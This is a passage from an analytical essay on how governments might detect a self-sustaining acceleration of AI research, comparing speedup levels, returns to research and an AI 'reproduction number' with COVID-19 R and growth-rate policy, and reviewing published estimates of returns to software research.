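| λ and β | 0.6 and 0.75 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Time for the first doubling | 2.4 months | 6 months |
| Change with each later doubling | 11% longer | 7% shorter |
| Time for five doublings | 15 months | 26 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 40 months | 45 months |
| Time for eleven doublings | 46.8 months | 47.8 months |
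| Time for twelve doublings | 54.4 months | 50.6 months |
| Multiple during the twelfth doubling | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Only the slow starter has a self-sustaining loop, yet it is behind for almost four years. It gets ahead at the twelfth doubling, when software is 4,096 times as efficient as at the start. After that the gap widens quickly. Twenty doublings take the slow starter about five and a half years and the fast starter almost thirteen.

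The level of speedup therefore matters more when the danger is near, and returns matter more when it is far away. If a dangerous capability needs four more doublings, the fast starter gets there in 11 months and the slow starter in 22. A government should then worry about the fast starter, even though its progress is already slowing. If the capability needs twenty doublings, the slow starter gets there first.

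The crossing point is sensitive to the starting level. If the slow starter begins at *m* = 3 instead of 2, it gets ahead at the seventh doubling, about 23 months after both laboratories start. Measurements of *m* could easily be off by that much, so predictions of the crossing are unlikely to be precise.

How fast an intelligence explosion unfolds depends on the starting pace and λ as well as on *r*. The slow starter's pace takes 45 months to double. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that, with *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. Part of that range overlaps with the slow starter's *r*, but a laboratory that starts with doublings of a month or two goes through many more of them in the same period.

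The reverse case, a fast fizzle, can also be dangerous. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they compare roughly to a year of recent progress from software, hardware and spending combined. This would happen without new chips, when AI could already do all of AI research. Perhaps for this reason, their policy proposal is a level trigger, even though their argument depends on *r*. Companies would commit not to push software progress beyond some multiple of its recent pace, such as five times, unless they had specific precautions in place.

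### What could weaken the loop

The derivation assumes that λ and β are constant and that research labour is the only input. The most practical objection is that research also needs computing power for experiments, so extra researchers are of little use without it. Past gains in software came while computing power was growing quickly, so the formula may attribute to researchers some gains that came from the added computing power.

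Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, builds this objection into the equation. Research input is a mixture of cognitive labour and experimental computing power, each with a weight of one half. Because the computing power is fixed, it holds back the loop as human labour does under partial automation, and it halves *r*. The paper's middle values for the other exponents, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, would give an *r* of 2.4 if only labour mattered, but *r* is 1.2 with experiments included. Some published values of *r* already include this reduction and others don't, so comparing them without checking can be misleading.

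Eth and Davidson give several replies to the objection. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time could catch bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop a run as soon as the result is clear.

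These replies help only if small experiments remain informative as models grow. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, and full scale grows with each generation, cheap GPT-3-sized experiments don't help them much. Chan, Winter and colleagues treat this as the central question. Based on the limited data, a software intelligence explosion seems impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

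Training time could also slow progress, because a large training run can take three months or more, and a laboratory can't build on a model it hasn't finished. Eth and Davidson answer that a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes thirty times as efficient, the laboratory could cut its runs to a third of their length and still use ten times as much effective computing power for the model. This answer looks fairly strong. When Davidson and Houlden made their simulated laboratories shorten training in step with progress, none of their headline probabilities changed by more than two percentage points. Shortening training this way means that a laboratory needs about a fifth more doublings of software to double its pace.

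There may also be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models have no such limit. In these models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But a second copy of a paper adds nothing, so additional researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. If there is such a limit, λ in the formula above would fall as the AI workforce grows, and *r* would fall with it. A value of *r* estimated from a few thousand human researchers might then be too high for a few million AI researchers.

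The last difficulty is that the mixture of human and AI labour is optimistic about partial automation, because enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) replaces the mixture with a set of research tasks that complement one another. In the extreme case, research needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, all the human researchers move to the remaining 10%, so research can go at most ten times as fast as with humans alone, even with unlimited AI labour. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, the limit is higher but still finite.

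Tadepalli's condition for an explosion therefore has two halves, and each works like *r* in that it must exceed 1:

- Efficiency returns are λη/β, where η is the percentage by which AI labour per chip rises when the technology improves by 1%.
- Capability returns are λμ/((1−σ)β), where μ is the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks when the technology improves by 1%, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another.

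If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability does, the laboratory spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Efficiency and capability both improved fast enough in 49% of Tadepalli's simulation draws, but Tadepalli warns against reading this share as the probability of an explosion.

When tasks are complementary, *s*·*r* alone can't show whether an explosion is possible, because a laboratory whose automation stalls at 90% can't have one, however high its *r* is. But in Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate without end even though AI never takes over the last human task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. A returns trigger would therefore have to track how quickly the remaining human work is disappearing as well as how efficient AI labour has become.

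### How large the acceleration could be

A government that knows *r* is above 1 still doesn't know whether to expect three or thirty years of progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden try to answer this by simulating what happens after AI takes over all of AI research, with hardware fixed. Their results depend mainly on three estimates.

The first is the initial speed-up. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much cognitive labour. Because of duplicated effort and limited experiments, they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Eth and Davidson roughly guess that the doubling time would fall from about six months to one or two. They add that the first fully capable systems might be expensive to run. If such a system needs thousands of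 seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people until efficiency improves.

The second estimate is *r* at the moment of full automation, and their median is 1.2. The third is how far software can improve before it hits a limit, which they put at 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. They got this range by comparing AI training with human learning and then guessing how much better than the brain a learning system could be. They describe much of this as guesswork.

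With hardware fixed, they arrive at these probabilities:

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They count progress from software and hardware together and assume that each contributed half of the recent total. In the speed-up they model, chips contribute nothing, so three years of total progress in one year (*m* = 3) requires six years of software progress. An initial software speed-up of 8 corresponds to an *m* of 4 for the same reason.

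To gauge how much the initial jump matters compared with returns, we can hold the pace constant after the jump. With Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up, this gives about a 60% chance of at least three years' progress in one year, and about a 17% chance of at least ten. Both are very close to the published figures, though partly by luck, since simulations that speed up offset others that slow down. For the same amounts of progress in four months, the check gives only 21% and zero, far below the published 41% and 12%. Progress over a whole year therefore depends mostly on the initial speed-up, while returns mainly affect how extreme the fastest months get.

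Returns also change as software improves. In the simulation, *r* falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and if it starts at 3, after two thirds. If the slow starter above is 36 doublings from the limit, its *r* falls to 1 after six doublings, about two and a half years in, and its multiple peaks at 2.6. A returns trigger would fire on the first day, but a level trigger set at 3 would never fire.

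That example depends heavily on the shape of the decline, and Davidson and Houlden say the shape they assume could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is close to the limit, or collapse early because further gains need huge experiments. If they stay high, the slow starter's progress is much closer to what the table shows. In either case, a reading of *r* slightly above 1 is weak evidence of how fast progress will eventually become.

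### Feedback outside software

The analysis so far has held hardware fixed, but AI can also help improve chip technology and, with robots, produce chips. Davidson and colleagues treat these as separate feedback loops, each with its own *r*, and add the values when the loops run together. A software loop with an *r* of 0.8 can't sustain acceleration alone, but if chip technology adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. The researchers put the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50% for software alone, about 75% for software and chip technology, and about 90% for all three loops. These rough judgements leave out regulation and other human constraints.

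*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models growth across a network of research sectors. Advances in one sector make research in others more productive, so automating software research can speed up chip research, which in turn speeds up software. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, the technological and economic feedback together must overcome the diminishing returns to ideas for growth to become explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

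In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI automates all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite output. No real economy would follow the equations that far. The other sectors need so little automation because a small contribution from each can make the combined feedback self-sustaining. The result holds even if some tasks resist automation, provided that AI takes over the others fast enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's finding that the speed of automation can matter more than whether it is complete.

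A returns trigger that covers only software could therefore fail to fire when the wider loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. The wider loop is slower, though, which leaves more time to respond. A laboratory can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new chips depend on manufacturing and construction that can take years. The wider loop is also harder for an AI company to measure, because much of it runs through firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, whose research doesn't appear in the company's own records.

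## What does the reproduction number of an epidemic add?

Epidemics also have a feedback loop, which sustains itself only when the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could base restrictions on the number of cases, how fast cases were growing, or the reproduction number. These options resemble the level, growth and returns triggers for AI research, so the pandemic offers some evidence about which quantities officials can use under pressure. In September 2026, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences proposed a reproduction number for AI research.

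### How fast an outbreak grows

The reproduction number of a disease, *R*, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. (It differs from the lower-case *r*, which stands for returns to research.) If *R* is 1.2, 100 infections lead to 120 more, those lead to 144, and the outbreak grows. If *R* is 0.8, 100 infections lead to 80 and then 64, and the chain dies out after about 500 infections in all. An outbreak with an *R* just below 1 can still do a lot of harm. At 0.95, the same 100 infections grow to a total of 2,000 before the chain ends.

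Epidemiologists write *R*₀ for the value of *R* when nobody is immune and nobody has taken precautions. The effective *R* is the value of *R* at a given moment, and in the simplest model it equals *R*₀ times the share of people still susceptible. The Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) uses an example *R*₀ of 2.5, the figure from the early outbreak in Wuhan. Once 60% of people are immune, the effective *R* is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, and cases stop rising. A lockdown also lowers the effective *R*, but only while people keep their distance.

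*R* alone doesn't determine how fast an outbreak grows, because a generation of infections can take days or years. In the simplest model, with *T* for the generation time (the average time from one infection to the next),

daily growth rate of cases = (*R* − 1) / *T*

With *R* at 1.5, cases grow by 10% a day if *T* is 5 days and by 5% a day if *T* is 10 days. After a month, daily cases have multiplied by twenty at the faster rate and by four and a half at the slower one. The Royal Society compares HIV, with an *R*₀ of around 2 in some populations, to influenza, with an *R*₀ of around 1.3. Influenza spreads much faster because its generations take days, while HIV's take months or years.

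The exact formula depends on how much generation times vary. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses a growth rate of ln(*R*)/*T*, which holds if every infection comes exactly *T* days after the previous one. In the first example, that gives about 8% a day instead of 10%. Under both formulas, the epidemic grows when *R* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

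### What governments acted on

In May 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a five-level COVID alert system. According to *PM statement on coronavirus* (2020), the level would depend mainly on *R* and the number of cases. By June, the government's scientific advisers were reporting the growth rate of cases alongside *R*.

The UK Health Security Agency's *The R value and growth rate* (2022) explains why officials published both *R* and the growth rate. *R* shows only whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking, while the growth rate also shows how quickly. The growth rate needs fewer assumptions, because analysts can calculate it without knowing the generation time. But neither figure replaces a count of infections. The agency notes that an *R* of 1 with 100,000 people infected is a very different situation from an *R* of 1 with 1,000 infected.

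Italy at first gave *R* a more prominent role. From 6 November 2020 it assigned each region to a yellow, orange or red tier. *The impact of school closure intervention during the third wave* matches the tiers to bands of *R*, with orange for values between 1 and 1.25. But *Impact of tiered restrictions on human activities* (Manica, Guzzetta and colleagues, 2021) counts 21 indicators in the full assessment, covering transmission, the burden on older people and hospitals, and the quality of monitoring. After the tiers came in, *R* fell below 1 in 85 of 107 provinces. The researchers estimate that the system prevented about 36% of the hospital admissions projected over the next three weeks if *R* had not changed. Some people would probably have become more careful anyway, so the true effect may be smaller.

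In 2021 Italy moved towards classifying regions by case levels. A decree in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2021), the country's official journal, applied red-tier rules from May to any region with more than 250 new cases a week per 100,000 people. VareseNews' *Il coprifuoco slitta alle 23. Bar, palestre e matrimoni* (2021) reported that on 17 May the cabinet changed the general criteria to give case numbers the most weight, citing the course of the epidemic and the progress of vaccination. Under the July rules, also in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, a region turned red only if it had at least 150 weekly cases per 100,000 people and its hospital wards and intensive care units were filling up.

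These levels were based on what health services could handle. The Italian Ministry of Health's *Covid-19 weekly monitoring, report 24* (2021) noted that incidence had fallen below 50 weekly cases per 100,000 in almost every region, a level at which contact tracers could contain the disease by following up individual cases. Hospital limits likewise reflect the number of beds. A level trigger for AI based on how long defences take to build would follow the same reasoning.

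Neither country tied restrictions to the growth rate alone, which suggests that officials wanted to know how severe the epidemic was as well as how it was changing. Nobody ran the alternatives side by side, so this doesn't show that a growth trigger would have worked badly. The analogy with AI is weaker here, because a high case count is itself a harm, while a high speedup multiple only makes harms more likely or harder to prepare for.

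### How late and uncertain the estimates were

British estimates of *R* described transmission from two to three weeks earlier, because people take time to develop symptoms and reach hospital. On 31 July 2020, *Government publishes changes to growth rates and R value* put *R* at 0.8–0.9 but warned of early signs of a rise that the estimate didn't yet reflect. Italy's estimates were 14 days old at each assessment, so the government reassessed the tiers frequently.

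The estimates were also often too imprecise to show whether *R* was above or below 1. The UK Health Security Agency lists 30 ranges for England in 2022. Seven lie entirely above 1, six lie entirely below it, and the other 17 include it. Fewer of the growth-rate ranges, 11 of 30, include zero. The difference comes from six occasions when the range for *R* had an upper limit of exactly 1.0. Rounding may explain all six, since the agency rounded upper limits up, to one decimal place.

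Part of the trouble is that *R* tends to stay near the threshold of 1, because people grow cautious when cases rise and relax when they fall. The returns measured by an AI trigger wouldn't necessarily stay near their threshold, but they would be near it at the most important time, when the feedback first becomes strong enough to sustain itself.

Even the published ranges may have been too narrow. The Royal Society found in August 2020 that they mostly reflected disagreement between different models' central estimates, rather than the full uncertainty. It said that arguably almost none of the available data was reliable enough to estimate *R* in real time, and recommended emphasizing the growth rate more. The methods later improved. The agency's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate* (2021) describes a statistical procedure for combining about a dozen models, as well as a score for the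 reliability of the result. Estimates based on few cases or clustered outbreaks carried a warning that they were not robust enough to guide policy on their own.

A wrong generation time affects estimates of *R* more than estimates of the growth rate. In *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) simulated an epidemic and analysed it with a generation time one third too short. The estimates of *R* changed noticeably, but the growth rate stayed mostly stable. By the simple formula, if cases grow by 10% a day and the true generation time is 5 days, *R* is 1.5, but an analyst who assumes 3.3 days gets 1.33. Both figures are above 1, so the error changes the estimated strength of the feedback but not the conclusion that cases are growing.

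The growth rate also depends on assumptions. Daily case counts are noisy, so analysts have to smooth them before calculating a growth rate, and Parag and colleagues show that the choice of smoothing can matter as much as the assumptions behind *R*. If an analyst knows the generation time well, *R* also gives the share of infections that must be prevented to stop growth, which is half at an *R* of 2. An *R* for AI could similarly show how much of the feedback a government would have to remove to end self-sustaining acceleration.

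*Instantaneous reproduction number and epidemic growth rate for predicting COVID-19 waves* (Llorca, Gómez-Acebo and colleagues, 2023) found that in Spain, *R* and the growth rate both peaked about four weeks before cases in the third to sixth waves. This lead is weaker evidence of useful warning than it seems. Cases keep rising for as long as the growth rate is positive, so the growth rate is bound to peak first. The study also used complete records, which officials didn't have at the time. For choosing a trigger, it matters more that *R* and the growth rate peaked together, so *R* gave no extra warning.

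### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller improvement in the next round of development. He measures capability, *x*, by how far the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. The pace of progress is

d*x*/d*t* = *b* · *f*(*x*) · e^Φ

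Here *b* is the baseline productivity of research, including people and computing power, and *f* shrinks as further progress becomes harder. The last factor is the boost from AI, which depends on how capable AI was one development cycle earlier. The length of that cycle, τ, is the generation time.

Three further quantities determine the strength of the feedback:

- *a*, the recursive gain, is how much a given improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research.
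- χ, the operational closure, is the fraction of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives testing, review and training and reaches a successor system.
- σ, the frontier hardening, is how much the same improvement reduces research productivity by using up easier ideas.

The reproduction number is R_AI = χ*a*/σ. Suppose *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, and AI cuts the cost of research tasks by 1%. This could raise research productivity by 3%, but only 1.5% reaches the next system, while harder problems take away 2%. R_AI is therefore 0.75, and the effect of the improvement fades over later cycles. If the laboratory removed its internal bottlenecks and χ rose to 0.8, R_AI would be 1.2 and the effect would grow.

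When *x* is the logarithm of software efficiency and the exponents are constant, R_AI equals *s*·*r*, the automated share times returns to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff and others, derives a closely related threshold from economic growth theory. Burtsev mainly adds the delay. When research moves very quickly relative to the development cycle, the effect of a small improvement grows at a rate of at most ln(R_AI)/τ, which is the epidemic formula for equal generation times. With R_AI at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect takes at least ten months to double, however many researchers and chips the laboratory adds. Shortening the cycle to three months lowers that minimum to five months.

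Burtsev simulated four strengths of feedback with a six-month cycle. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway between today's capability and the limit of current methods, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) 80% of the way to that limit. Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years, a figure he chose to match a survey median of 2050. The R_AI values below follow from his formula, and the times are his results.

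| Scenario | R_AI at the start | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev presents these as illustrations, not forecasts. No one has directly measured the recursive gain, how closure rises with capability, or how fast research gets harder. The baseline is also questionable, because the surveyed experts presumably already allowed for some help from AI when they gave their dates.

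The feedback weakens as capability approaches the limit, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, so R_AI ends up below 1 in every scenario. But a new architecture or training method could move the limit and raise R_AI again. Self-sustaining acceleration could therefore come in several episodes, and a trigger would need to be able to fire again after being reset.

### Would it give earlier warning than the capability curve?

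Burtsev writes that changes in the feedback "may become detectable before the most visible phase of acceleration". This is a cautious claim, and the simulations don't test it, because they include no measurement error and no method of detection. His equations do allow a partial check. If baseline productivity is constant and the delay is negligible, they imply

growth rate of the pace = σ · (R_AI − 1) · pace

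The pace therefore starts to rise exactly when R_AI passes 1, so someone who could measure the pace perfectly would see the change just as early. If there is a delay, the pace starts to rise somewhat later. In practice, R_AI gives a much earlier warning only if its inputs are easier to measure than a small rise in the pace.

The potential head start is large in the transient takeoff scenario. R_AI is 1.5 from the first day, but the pace takes about seven years to double, according to an approximate solution of the equations. A level trigger set at *m* = 2 would fire less than a year and a half before AGI, while a trigger based on a perfect reading of R_AI would fire more than eight years before.

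The weak supercriticality scenario has the opposite problem. R_AI stays above 1 for roughly five years, yet the pace rises by less than 2%. A returns trigger would fire, as defined, over an acceleration too small to notice. AGI still comes eleven years sooner than without feedback, mainly because AI makes up for research getting harder. Feedback can also matter a great deal before R_AI crosses 1, the point where self-amplification starts. In the smooth scaling scenario, R_AI never reaches 0.2, but feedback still brings ASI forward by about 22 years.

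A better reason to want R_AI is that a good estimate of it could separate feedback from changes in staff and chips, which the capability curve can't do.

That estimate would require several measurements that companies don't currently publish. A laboratory could estimate the recursive gain by randomly assigning research teams either its newest model or the previous one for a full development cycle. It could estimate closure by tracing which of the resulting improvements end up in the next model. Hardening is more difficult to estimate, because teams with the same tools and budget would have to attempt comparable improvements on successive generations of models. Testing the claim of early warning would take a series of such estimates, recorded before anyone knew how the pace would change.

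The estimates would also have to be precise. If each of the three quantities has an independent error of 20%, their combination has an error of about 35%. A true R_AI of 1.2 could then easily be estimated as anything from 0.8 to 1.6. That might be precise enough to recognise the rapid transition, where R_AI starts at 3.75, but not to identify weak supercriticality. An experiment that lasts a whole development cycle also gives its result at least one cycle late, just as epidemiologists must wait for one generation of infections to cause the next.

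Even accurate figures from every company could miss a self-sustaining loop between them. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through published research, shared software or staff who move. Neither can sustain acceleration alone, but together they reach 1.1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories that exchange improvements freely get from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years. Three that are more secretive take 6.1 years, even with 25% more research effort. The numbers are invented, but the examples show why a returns trigger may have to cover the whole industry. British officials dealt with a similar problem by publishing *R* for regions as well as for England as a whole.

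### How far the analogy goes

| Epidemic | AI research |
|---|---|
| New cases per day | Pace of progress, or the speedup multiple *m* |
| Growth rate of cases | Growth rate of *m* |
| Effective *R* | R_AI, or *s*·*r* |
| Generation time | Time from an AI system to the successor it helped build |
| Spread of immunity | Ideas getting harder to find |
| Susceptible share | Automated share |

The first row shows why neither *R* nor the growth rate is enough. Ord's steady tenfold speedup is like an epidemic with an *R* of 1 and a very high number of cases.

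The last two rows fit less well. In an epidemic, the susceptible share falls as immunity rises, because each person who becomes immune is one fewer who can catch the disease. In AI research, ideas can get harder to find while the automated share rises. The direction also differs. A new disease usually starts with *R* at its highest and slows as immunity spreads, while AI feedback may start below 1 and strengthen as AI takes over more of the work.

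The closest parallel is therefore Britain in the summer of 2020, when *R* was below 1 and officials were watching for it to rise as restrictions eased. The Royal Society considered it virtually impossible to detect the exact moment when transmission accelerates, because new chains of infection build up slowly and the data arrive late. It suggested that a sudden slowing in the decline of cases should raise the alarm, before growth resumed. The equivalent for AI would be to act when a fading speedup stops fading, even if *m* isn't yet rising.

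The most serious difference is the number of observations. An estimate of *R* for England averages over thousands of broadly similar infections, while AI research produces a new generation of models only a few times a year. OpenAI's framework implies a pace of about twenty weeks per generation for 2024. At that pace, three years would give only eight generations, few enough that the British health agency's warning about small numbers would apply to every estimate. If the measured feedback varied by 30% between generations for reasons unrelated to any trend, an average over all eight would still be off by about 11%, and by then the true value would probably have changed.

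An average is hard to estimate when a few events account for most of the total. In many outbreaks, about 20% of infected people cause 80% of further infections, so epidemiologists need many cases to estimate *R*. A few discoveries may likewise account for much of the progress in AI. Reasoning models, for example, came from a change in training methods that was hard to predict from earlier generations. An estimate of R_AI could be too low if it came from the generations before such a discovery, and far too high if it came from the generation that made it.

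The length of a generation is also changing, partly because AI speeds up the work. If laboratories shorten their cycles, progress can accelerate more sharply even if R_AI stays the same. Generation times also change in an epidemic, for example when infected people isolate sooner, but contact tracers can measure the change by studying pairs of cases. An improvement in AI has no single identifiable successor to pair it with. Some of it may help build the next model within weeks, and some may wait for a large training run.

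Finally, AI improvements have no natural unit, unlike infections, so R_AI depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year. On a logarithmic scale, progress is steady and R_AI is 1. On a scale that counts efficiency directly, the yearly gains go from 1 to 2 to 4, and R_AI is above 1. Burtsev avoids this ambiguity by fixing a logarithmic scale and a set of tasks, but a different set could give a different answer. Governments would have to agree on the scale before they could agree on whether the threshold had been crossed.

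## Can anyone tell whether returns to research exceed one?

No one can tell yet. Most published estimates of *r* for AI software have central values between 0.8 and 2, and their error ranges usually include 1. A single disputed correction, for the computing power that experiments need, would bring every central estimate for AI below 1. Even perfect measurements of past progress wouldn't show whether an acceleration will continue.

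### Estimates from past research

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input, using data from years when humans did the research. If efficiency doubles every 12 months while research input doubles every 18 months, *r* is 1.5.

The best data come from computer chess. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test each proposed change and record how much it raises the program's rating. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have raised the rating by the same amount, and used the number of tests as the research input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports their estimate of *r* as 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the true value is above 1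 is about one in eight.

For four other fields, the researchers had much less data, only an average growth rate of efficiency over several years and the number of people publishing. They started with a broad range of possible values for *r* and updated it using that single growth rate.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | What became more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Computing time for a given strength of play |
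| Linear programming | 1.1 | Running time |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Computing power for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of training experience |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Running time |

Estimates for computer vision range from 0.8 to 2.4, and none of those above 1 is statistically distinguishable from 1. For comparison, economists have put *r* at about 0.3 for the whole US economy, and Davidson has estimated it at about 5 for AI chips.

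Researchers disagree about which row to trust. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, because its data are best. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, give the most weight to computer vision, because it is closest to today's leading AI systems. They then raise the estimate, perhaps by a factor of up to two for improvements made after the main training run, and plausibly by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. They get a range of 1 to 4, which they lower to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move an estimate across 1.

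Ho and Whitfill added language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. Chan, Winter and colleagues list the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and they are the kind of AI that matters most here, so at face value this is the best evidence that returns are high enough for an explosion.

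*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) calculates whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration while people still do part of the work. It measures capability with an index from Epoch AI. Self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, the researchers estimate that each point has raised productivity by only about 9% since coding agents appeared, though that figure has been growing.

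Dividing 9 by 15 gives about 0.6, a rough estimate of *s*·*r*, the automated share times returns to research. This isn't enough to determine *r*, because a laboratory with an automated share of 0.4 and an *r* of 1.5 would produce the same 0.6 as one with a share of 0.75 and an *r* of 0.8. The first laboratory could cross the threshold by automating more of its research, but the second couldn't cross it even with full automation.

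### Problems with the data

Ho and Whitfill are sceptical of their own estimate for language models. They measured research input by counting papers on natural language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models depend on residual connections, a technique that lets information skip layers of a network and that drew heavily on work in computer vision. But adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of research that never helped language models.

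The missing research biases *r* only if it grew at a different rate from the research counted. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside AI companies. If so, including it would lower the growth of research input and raise *r*. But academic ideas may be of little use at the scale of the largest models, in which case leaving them out is correct.

The output figures are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software efficiency, so they had to assume that progress was steady, although reasoning models may have sped it up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) raises the possibility that most software progress comes from better training data. Much of the measured gain may also come from a handful of algorithms that help more as training runs get bigger. Researchers with fixed hardware couldn't count on gains from those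 algorithms, but they might still improve the data, since AI can filter text and write new practice problems.

Most estimates for AI also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. An automated workforce grows directly when *running* AI gets cheaper, but the figures for vision and language models concern the cost of *training* it. Cheaper training lets a company build a more capable model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. The growth model assumes that doubling training efficiency doubles research labour. If it multiplies labour by only 1.5, an *r* of 1.4 is equivalent to about 0.8. If it multiplies labour by 2.5, perhaps because one brilliant researcher can do what a thousand mediocre ones can't, the equivalent is about 1.9.

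The fitted exponents also give reason for caution. Chan, Winter and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either one alone. It may be, but the speed of an explosion depends on both. With the same *r* and a more plausible λ of 0.6, Chan and colleagues' estimate of the time to a tenfold acceleration rises from about 17 months to about 37 months.

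Past returns may not last either. Tadepalli points out that each idea can be found only once, and that AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. An estimate based on the last decade includes those gains, but an automated laboratory starting today could not repeat them.

### The dispute over computing power

The largest disagreement concerns experiments. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022, and it shows how much depends on the treatment of computing power. By their figures, OpenAI's computing spend doubled about 1.9 times a year and its staff about 1.2 times, while the training efficiency of language models doubled about 1.6 times a year. The same three numbers give very different values of *r*:

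| Treatment of computing power | *r* |
|---|---|
| Ignore it and credit all progress to staff | 1.3 |
| Count it as an input that keeps growing | 0.95 |
| Count it, then hold it fixed while AI labour grows | 0.3 |

The last row is relevant to an explosion on fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill weight computing power at two thirds because they guess it takes 59% to 75% of research spending. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should match its contribution to output. When hardware stops growing, only the remaining third of the research input can respond to better AI, so *r* falls by a factor of three. They apply the same cut to their estimates based on paper counts, which puts all the central values below 1.

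Davidson and Houlden gave computing power a weight of one half and got an *r* of 1.2. With a weight of two thirds, their other assumptions would give 0.8. The estimate would fall to 1 at a weight of about 58%, just below Ho and Whitfill's range. The two teams reach opposite conclusions largely because of a modest difference in one number, which both had to guess.

The choice of weight can matter more than the statistical error. If the uncertainty in the language-model estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that *r* exceeds 1 is about 97% with no correction for computing power, 41% with a weight of one half and 7% with a weight of two thirds. A larger collection of papers would narrow the interval but wouldn't help in choosing between these three figures.

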